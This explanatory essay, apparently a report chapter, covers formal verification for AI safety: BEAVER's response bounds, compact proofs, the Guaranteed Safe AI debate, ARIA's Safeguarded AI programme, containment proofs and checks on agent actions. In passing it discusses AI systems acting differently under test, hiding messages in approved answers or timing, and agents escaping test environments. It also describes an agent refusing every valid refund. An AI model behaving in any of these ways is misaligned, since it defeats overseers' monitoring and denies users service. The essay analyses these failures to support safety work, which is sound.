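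The region is also harder to define for text. The safeNLP benchmark, for example, covers questions about whether a user is talking to a robot. Researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained those lists. The verifier then checks whether a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. A proof covers the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

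With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, too many to check one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box may, in the worst case, have to query all of them. It therefore recommends sets of prompts whose structure a verifier can exploit.

The paper also argues against limiting how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. Such a limit would make proofs easier, but it would prevent the model from focusing sharply on one part of the input, which some tasks require.

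Some researchers verify only part of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million parameters. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a transformer uses. The bounds hold for small changes to a given input. They cover individual early layers on five text samples, but not GPT-2's final output.

### Bounds on a model's responses

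*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) fixes the prompt and examines what the model might write, without analyzing the network's internals. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A separate program, called the oracle, checks whether each finished response is acceptable. The aim is to bound P, the total probability of acceptable responses.

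BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved one. If it is complete, the oracle judges it, and if not, the language model supplies the probabilities of every possible next token. At any moment,

(probability of responses judged acceptable) ≤ P ≤ 1 − (probability of responses judged unacceptable).

Suppose the responses judged acceptable so far have a total probability of 0.55, those judged unacceptable have 0.15, and 0.30 is unresolved. Then P lies between 0.55 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if P is below 0.9 and "safe" otherwise, so this prompt is already certain to be risky. If 0.9 falls between the bounds, the prompt cannot yet be classified.

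The tests covered five open models and used 300 prompts per task, most of them designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the toxicity and insecure-code tasks, responses could be up to 32 tokens long.

| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
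| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that sampled responses at random, using less than a quarter of the computation. Each prompt took about two minutes.

These are the largest models in any of the work described here, but the guarantee is narrow. It covers one prompt, one way of choosing tokens and a response of about two dozen words. A "safe" prompt can still lead to an unacceptable response up to 10% of the time. The result also depends on the oracle, which for toxicity is another neural network. If that network fails to flag an insult, BEAVER will count the insult as acceptable.

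Wadhwa and colleagues also obtained statistical bounds by verifying a random sample of prompts. They found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy test were risky for every model, meaning that the model would reveal a leaked email address more than 10% of the time. This figure applies only to the collection of hostile prompts they sampled from.

The tree grows rapidly with the length of the response, so BEAVER can't cover the long chains of reasoning that many models write before they answer. The researchers instead sampled chains from two reasoning models and verified the answers that followed. Even when a chain contained code that passed the security check, the final answer was certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, which someone who read only the reasoning would have missed.

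### Proofs based on how a model works

If researchers understand what a network does internally, they may be able to prove something about it without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 transformers with about 8,300 parameters each. Every model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. Because there are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, the researchers could also run them all and measure the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models.

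The models simply give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 therefore gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention, slightly more than the three 39s combined.

A proof can use this method to cover many inputs at once. One proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst about their order. Other proofs simplify the model further. Where the researchers couldn't explain part of the calculation, the proof had to assume that this part did as much harm as possible.

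| Proof | Estimated operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and the direct path from input to output | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more, although they are about the same models. Small unexplained errors in different parts of a model mostly do no harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the case in which they all push the answer the wrong way. Gross and colleagues call these errors "structureless" and identify their build-up as a main obstacle. The build-up would probably be worse in a model with dozens of layers, since each layer can amplify the errors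 of the one before.

These proofs guarantee average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely, so a model with a proven accuracy of 95.3% could still fail on any particular input. The method also needs a precise definition of the right answer, which is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test whether researchers have understood a model, because a faithful explanation gives a shorter proof and a tighter bound.

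## What would a guarantee about an AI system have to contain?

A proof that a self-driving car's controller will brake doesn't show that the car will stop in time, which also depends on the brakes, the road and other road users. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to describe the system's surroundings mathematically, define what counts as safe, and prove that the system stays safe. Leading critics accept that AI can help find the proofs but doubt that anyone can write the descriptions and definitions well enough.

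### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification says which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if these parts give it a quantitative guarantee and meet three conditions:

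- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, which people should ideally decide together.
- The verifier provides a proof, a bound on a probability, or a comparable assurance, such as an estimate that becomes exact with unlimited computing.
- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should allow for more outcomes than could really happen, never fewer.

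One of their examples is an AI that translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires the old and new programs to behave in the same way and the new one to lack certain security flaws. The world model only has to describe the inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. An AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate is at the other extreme, and would need a model of how the climate responds to each one.

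They argue that testing alone can't provide such guarantees. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably low under the same conditions, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. An advanced AI might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade in the 1870s. A better theory of engineering later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved this without machine-checked proofs, so the comparison is a better argument for theory than for formal verification.

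They grade the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested against models people wrote | Ordinary language, which an AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
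| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks recognising some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, also using internal states |
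| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

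(The three scales are independent, so level 5 in one column isn't equivalent to level 5 in another.)

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A machine-checked proof can reach level 9 even if nobody can read it. BEAVER's single-prompt bounds on a language model's responses also qualify, but they don't cover what happens after someone reads a response.

### Proof as a means of control

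A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, had made a bolder argument. They call proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, because even a superintelligent system can't prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. (It might still get a false proof past a faulty checker, as people did with Lean in 2026.)

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI would discover useful algorithms and turn them into proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Powerful computers would run only this kind of code. People would keep control of the specifications, and AI would help them spot omissions. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of this software won't be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily.

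Dalrymple and colleagues allow the neural network to stay as opaque as it is now, provided that the verifier approves either the system itself or each output before it takes effect.

Both plans depend on AI that finds proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs AI to write code and proofs quickly and in large amounts, which they admitted it couldn't fully do in 2023. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a prover only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker, so that it learns little it could misuse. The forecast about proving has held up well, since agents have now written proofs about compilers and widely used software libraries. But much of that work came from general-purpose models that know a great deal about the world, not from isolated provers.

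### If the world model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million according to the world model, and that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. If h is the probability of harm when the model is wrong, then

P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × h.

The proof does not bound h, which could be as high as 1. The bound on harm is then 0.01000099, or about 1%, which is ten thousand times the figure in the proof. Even if the verifier showed that harm was impossible within the model, the bound would still be 1%. To bring it down to two in a million with the original proof, developers would need to reduce the chance of a model error to about one in a million.

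The real risk could be much lower than 1%. If a wrong model led to harm only once in a thousand cases, the total risk would be about 11 in a million. But developers would have to get both the one-in-a-thousand figure and the 1% from tests or expert judgement.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a system that acts repeatedly. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, and the proof covers n steps, then the system meets its specification with probability at least

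(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a controller acts ten times a second and ε is one in a million, it takes 864,000 steps a day, so the guarantee for the whole day is only about 42%. Verifying the system for a minute at a time would make each proof easier, but the chances of a model error would still add up over the day unless someone noticed the errors and corrected them.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

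Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of these plans in 2024. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes his main point, that any proof will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain" versions of the world. (Ammann is one of Dalrymple's co-authors but wrote the reply on her own behalf.) Dickson also says that advocates hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe correctly replied that Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that include a probability of harm. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better.

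Ammann answers the main point by arguing that a model can be reliable without being exact. The braking car from the last section needs v(v + 1)/2 metres to stop from speed v, so it can start 10 metres from the wall at v = 4. On a wet road, the car might spend two steps at each speed. A cautious model allows for either one or two steps at each speed, which makes the longest stopping distance v(v + 1). The proof then covers both kinds of road, but the car can start at no more than v = 2. On ice, the car might spend four steps at each speed and need 12 metres to stop from v = 2, so it would hit the wall despite the proof.

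Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, and she suggests one for biology too. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists could check whether any of its proteins can get it through the surface of a human cell, rather than simulate a whole body. She accepts that this would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that the screening system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities. The choice of property also matters, because a virus that destroyed the world's wheat would pass a test for human infection.

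In a comment on Ammann's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, calls it "risible" to claim that such approximations can be both sound and informative. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he adds that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers now have to convince people that the world model is accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two replies to such doubts. The first is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can get them right.

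They also want to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup if the world stops matching the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. He is right that adding a monitor means admitting the model may be wrong, but it could still do a lot of good by lowering h. If a monitor caught 99% of dangerous model errors in time, the bound in the earlier example would fall from 1% to about 0.01%. The 99% figure would probably have to come from testing, though, and the backup would have to be safe too.

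More recent work also treats the world model as a major difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as "challenging to construct" and notes that guarantees could cover only some parts of a system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models with measurable errors and a structure that people can analyse formally. Yu (2026) says in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions wouldn't be enough, because mistakes in observation, memory, planning or later updates can also lead to unsafe decisions.

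### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. They could also choose something easier to measure, such as the number of injuries. But a measure that tracks harm in ordinary situations may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

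Ammann would avoid a general definition. Engineers would list the states that a particular system must not enter, and they might not have to prove that the AI avoids them by itself. In one design, they verify only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the AI's next move. With this design, an AI could drive the braking car in any way that kept the certificate B, which compares the braking distance with the distance to the wall, at or below zero. If its next move would raise B above zero, the brakes would take over.

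This approach works when people agree on what to avoid, such as hitting a wall. Ammann says it isn't promising for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended. She considers it better suited to electrical grids and supply chains, which people understand well.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about such well-understood systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about current and near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He adds that the two arguments often come from different people. It's a fair criticism of the debate as a whole, since most of the AI systems people worry about today are built on language models.

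### Networks, hardware and people

Hatfield-Dodds also says that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro, in a comment on her post, says the same of transformers. Their solution is a gatekeeper, a small, trusted program that checks the AI's proof that a proposed action is safe before the AI can take it.

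If the AI's proposal is a program or a delivery schedule, this mostly answers the objection. It helps less when the specification refers to things that only a neural network can recognise. A proof might show that a car stops whenever its network reports a pedestrian, but the network could fail to report one. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* lists "ontology" among the approach's unsolved problems. In this example, that means connecting the word "pedestrian" in the specification to actual people on the road.

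Ammann is considering AI systems that may be able to manipulate people, and such a system could hide a message in an approved answer. She suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,023 answers were acceptable, the AI would have 1,024 options, counting declining, and its choice could convey up to ten bits. Programmers can write the same program in an enormous number of ways, so this safeguard would be hard to apply to software. Another commenter noted that the AI could also convey information by how long it took to answer.

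Proofs about software also leave out the machine it runs on. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers formally verified the onboard software, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself or the possibility of a defective transistor. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in a proof. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. That could connect a proof to a particular chip, but someone would still have to check that the manufacturer had built the chip as designed.

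Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs for physical devices, including machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In his comment, Omohundro explains that a safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would have to be unable to make any others. Engineers have a much better chance of proving that a machine is limited to the list, but the safety of the listed sequences would depend on the board's judgement. This guarantee is also narrower than the one in the 2023 paper, which described AI that would only synthesise designs "provably safe for humans".

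People are hard to model as well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the ways a person might behave and requiring the verifier to check every one. A self-driving car may have to drive very slowly if the list includes pedestrians who jump out at the last moment, but the proof won't cover them if they are left out. Ammann thinks the approach is better suited to problems where individual differences average out, as they might with a city's demand for electricity.

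### Would restricted systems be useful enough?

Hatfield-Dodds expects neural networks to keep outperforming verified software at the tasks they do best, which would give companies a reason to continue using them. He also thinks it would be hard to limit AI to tools, because anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically.

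Omohundro replies that an AI that only takes formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. But people would first have to state the problem formally, which is often the hard part. He agrees that people could easily turn tools into agents, and wants secure hardware and other infrastructure that such agents can't subvert. He says governments could regulate very large data centres, but small models that run on phones may also become dangerous.

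Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers have to pay for thorough testing again with every new AI system, but could reuse specifications and verification methods. This could make guarantees cheaper in the long run, although a world model would still need updating as the world changed.

The best evidence on usefulness comes from language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 38 studies and found no method that was sound, complete and scalable, captured what people meant, and kept the agent useful. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Two newer benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The only method shown to be used in production was monitoring agents as they run, which gives guarantees only one or a few steps ahead.

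### What better provers would change

With a perfect prover, developers could prove true claims about code and models with little effort and replace the proofs whenever the software changed. They could also find contradictions in a world model or prove that a simple model allows for everything a more detailed one does. None of this would show that the detailed model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to measure.

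A prover also can't decide how much risk is acceptable, inspect a chip factory or persuade a competitor to accept the same restrictions.

The main disagreement is about how much AI will help people write the models and specifications. Dickson argues that much of the difficulty comes before the proving starts, and that if only a superintelligent AI can overcome it, the help will come too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of a model and find cases its authors have overlooked. But she doesn't want AI to do all the modelling, because it could introduce mistakes or deliberate deception. Experts would therefore still have to audit the result.

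So far, proving has improved faster than at least some kinds of specification writing. Provers took about two years to master PutnamBench, while the 2026 system that translates English into temporal logic still usually failed to match the reference formula. The tasks are very different, but the contrast gives Dickson some support.

Dalrymple ran a research programme on these ideas at ARIA, a British government agency. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) dropped the programme's plan to build specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that Dalrymple announced his departure in April 2026 and now instead favours an approach based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true.

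## What has been tried so far to build such guarantees?

The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme started in 2024 to build AI systems with proven limits on the harm they could cause. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the plan's central machine-learning work before anyone had tested it. The programme now focuses on proving properties of software. Narrower guarantees are possible today, but most concern the software around a model rather than the model's behaviour.

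### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan as the programme's first director. He wanted to use general-purpose AI models to build a "gatekeeper", which would let another AI act only within limits that people had agreed. For an electricity grid, it would have worked roughly like this:

1. AI assistants of about human ability help experts write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. People review every change.
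2. A training process turns another AI model into a controller for the grid, favouring controllers that are easy to verify.
3. A third AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a simple, verified program checks the proof.
4. The controller goes into use only if the checker accepts.

The AI in the third step could be far more capable than any person, because the checker would reject its mistakes. The assistants in the first step had only human review to catch their mistakes, so Dalrymple limited their ability.

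The proof had to show that, for every starting condition C in a large set of plausible ones,

P(something unsafe happens, starting from C) ≤ p.

This is stricter than a limit on the average. Suppose a controller has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident on an ordinary day and a 20% chance on a stormy one, and one day in a hundred is stormy. Its average risk is only about 0.3%, so it would meet a 1% limit on average risk. It would fail Dalrymple's test with the same limit, because its risk on a stormy day is above 1%.

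He also gave an example of a safety specification:

P(someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

Under this specification, harm counts when the controller cuts off a hospital that would otherwise have kept its power, but not when a storm would have cut the hospital off whatever the controller did. The harm counts even if the same decision saved ten other hospitals. A controller that never does anything meets this specification, so developers also need to specify what the AI should achieve, as Dalrymple's plan did.

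### Three objections, three technical areas

Dalrymple designed each part of the programme to answer a common objection to guarantees:

| Area in 2024 | Objection | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding: a language for models and specifications, and a proof checker | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded it and renamed it "Tooling" |
| 2. Machine learning: the AI that writes models, finds proofs and controls systems | An AI that met such a specification couldn't compete | Cancelled it |
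| 3. Applications: use in a real organisation | People would choose ordinary AI anyway | Let early projects finish, then switched to cybersecurity |

(ARIA has since renumbered the areas, so "TA2" in its newer documents means applications.)

Dalrymple wanted a demonstration by the end that an AI with guarantees could do better than existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or running a supply chain. He hoped this would eventually persuade companies and governments to use the most powerful AI only with such guarantees. He thought they might agree if the approach could deal with the main dangers within 15 years and earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn in the meantime.

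Work did begin on the first and third areas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Mirco Giacobbe, whose neural ranking functions for chips we saw earlier, leads one that extends such certificates to systems that involve chance. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications by April 2025.

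A team led by the start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. That is useful groundwork for a world model, but it isn't yet a guarantee about an AI system.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA planned to give all £18 million for the second area to one non-profit organisation. It had funded up to five teams to write proposals over three and a half months, and the winner was to start work at the beginning of 2026.

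ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), an interview with Dalrymple, confirms that ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple says he had already thought that ARIA would probably choose no team. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once.

ARIA has given three reasons for the changes. The first, from the interview, is that general-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon exist anyway.

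This was a good reason not to fund a specialised prover, given how well general-purpose agents now write proofs. It was a weaker reason to cancel the rest of the work, which included training controllers that are easy to verify. Dalrymple cited a measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, of how well models do software tasks. A model can become much better at programming without neural networks becoming easier to prove things about.

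The second reason comes from the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026. In it, Nora Ammann, whose defence of guaranteed safe AI appeared in the last section, writes that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann had by then replaced Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as a technical adviser.

The third reason concerns ARIA's plan to show that companies could offer powerful AI through guaranteed systems, which would be much safer than giving everyone a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI has since proved that assumption false. ARIA therefore also dropped its next call for projects on physical systems, although existing projects could continue.

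Secondary reports are right that ARIA cancelled planned work, but the reason was not a failed experiment. The gatekeeper plan as a whole remains untested. The second and third reasons concern whether people would adopt guarantees rather than whether engineers could build them.

### The second thesis

Ammann moved the £18 million to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. She describes four lines of work on these tools. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

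The first is theory. Engineers already have separate mathematical languages for electronic circuits, physical motion and random events, but a power grid involves all three. ARIA's researchers are looking for a common foundation that would let people combine models written in these different languages. Ammann compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, the theory that led to modern databases.

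The second is infrastructure. Today's proof assistants store proofs as text files for people to read. Ammann wants a database that accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof and can add a fact without rechecking everything else.

The third is tools for the people who direct the agents. If agents write all the proofs and a checker accepts them, most of the remaining risk is in the specifications and assumptions, so Ammann wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions.

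The fourth is about institutions. Its problems include how a regulator could know that a proof is about the system a company actually runs, and how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

ARIA is starting with cybersecurity, though neural controllers and physical systems are still part of the thesis. Ammann leaves open how fast the tools will progress to other fields and how much depends on AI models staying as easy to steer as they are now.

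### Eight projects on real software

In May 2026, ARIA asked for teams to build security software whose main properties have machine-checked proofs, with AI doing most of the proving. To explain why the effort of proof matters so much, the call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites the seL4 kernel, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or about one person-year per 340 lines.

The call cites the combined results of the nine models in the vericoding benchmark as evidence that AI can lower this cost. Those results come from small programs, so they provide little evidence about kernels.

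ARIA planned to spend £20 million on three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers. It has since announced eight projects with £22 million in total funding. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The call divides the work into eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the team then reviews the results and chooses its next target. The attackers can watch the whole development process, which should help them find gaps between the proof and the real system. But they must test every team's software each cycle, so a week without a successful attack would be only modest evidence that a component is secure.

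ARIA has reported the aims of the eight projects but no results. The first cycle was due to begin on 1 September 2026, so the teams could have finished little by the autumn. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the cut-off for the next batch of proposals, so more teams may join.

ARIA argues that defenders should eventually have the advantage, because attackers will have no flaws left to exploit if software provably does only what its specification allows. This argument covers attacks on the behaviour of code, but not tricking employees, misconfiguring systems, tampering with a supplier's software, or reading secrets from a chip's physical side effects. ARIA estimates in its call that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so preventing all of them would still leave most of that cost.

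### Isolation

In 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments several times, which is why developers want containment software that they can rely on.

Such software guarantees isolation. Suppose two programs, A and B, share a computer and have no permission to communicate. A confidentiality proof shows that if we run the computer twice and change only A's secrets, the data available to B is the same both times. An integrity proof shows that A can't change B's data. Neither proof assumes anything about A, which could be a text editor or a hostile AI.

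This guarantee covers the software around the model. It would hold however the model behaved, so it gives no information about how the model will behave. An agent permitted to send email can still send harmful messages.

Isolation proofs also assume that the hardware works as modelled and that someone has set the permissions correctly. The proofs for seL4, for example, do not cover timing. If an agent could send one bit per millisecond by varying the speed of its operations, it could leak about 11 megabytes a day without breaking any proven property.

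The best practical evidence comes from HACMS, a research programme of the American defence agency DARPA. Its engineers put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles. Ammann writes that the components withstood sustained attack by testers, even on a helicopter that carries people. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive, so ARIA isn't a neutral judge of the programme. HACMS tested the vehicles against human attackers, but an AI agent working continuously inside the system may be harder to contain.

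Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as the next step. Power stations and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires, but many of their connections now run over the internet. A proof could show that the firewall lets through only messages from approved connections. That would help only if there were no other way in, such as a forgotten maintenance modem.

### Checking an agent's actions

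A stricter system also checks each action before the agent can carry it out. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent give refunds under a written policy: the order must be less than 30 days old, and the refund can't be more than £100. A programmer can write this as

allowed = (age < 30) and (amount ≤ 100),

and put a small program between the agent and the payment system. If the program is correct and the agent has no other access to the payment system, no refund can break the rule. Amazon's authorization engine, which its engineers verified in Dafny, makes decisions of a similar kind about who may use what.

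The rule says nothing about totals, though, so the agent could give the same customer ten refunds of £100. To prevent this, the shop could set a limit L on the sum of all refunds, T, and allow a refund of amount a only if

T + a ≤ L.

T starts at zero, and every permitted refund keeps it at or below L, so "T is at most L" is an invariant as long as the program handles refunds one at a time. If two requests for £40 arrive together when L is £100 and T is £60, both can pass the check and bring the total to £140. The program therefore has to finish recording one refund before it checks the next, and the proof has to show that it does.

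The check also depends on accurate data. If the agent can edit the order's date, it can make any order look recent. The guarantee rules out only refunds that break the policy, so the agent could refuse every valid request and still satisfy the guarantee.

A company can write exact rules for refunds, but a rule such as "don't send anything confidential" requires a person or another AI to decide what is confidential. If an AI decides, the rule is only as reliable as that AI's judgement.

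### Checking a model's answers

Amazon offers a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's rules. A language model first translates a document, such as a policy on parental leave, into logical rules, which people at the company can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into the same logic, and a solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules.

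Suppose the policy gives parental leave to anyone who has worked full-time for at least 12 months. An employee says, "I've been here for two years," and the chatbot replies that she qualifies. The solver looks for a case in which everything she said is true and the reply is false. It finds one, since she might have worked part-time. The chatbot can then ask about her hours before it answers.

The guarantee is that if both translations are right, an approved answer follows from the company's rules. The rules may still be out of date, and the employee may have given the wrong facts.

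Having a language model translate rules and answers into a form a solver can check gives a weaker guarantee than propose and check. When a language model suggests a wrong invariant to a verifier, the mistake can only waste computing time. A wrong translation can lead the solver to approve a wrong answer, because the solver checks only the translation, not the original text. The translating model is therefore part of the trusted base. A company can check the translated rules once, but checking the translation of every answer by hand is impractical.

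Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%, but a single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a checker that approved all the correct answers and half of the wrong ones would be 99% accurate. Customers need to know separately what share of wrong answers the service approves and what share of correct ones it rejects, measured on questions like their own.

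This guarantee comes closer than any other in this section to being about a model's output. But the chatbot makes as many mistakes as before, and the service only stops some of them from reaching the user.
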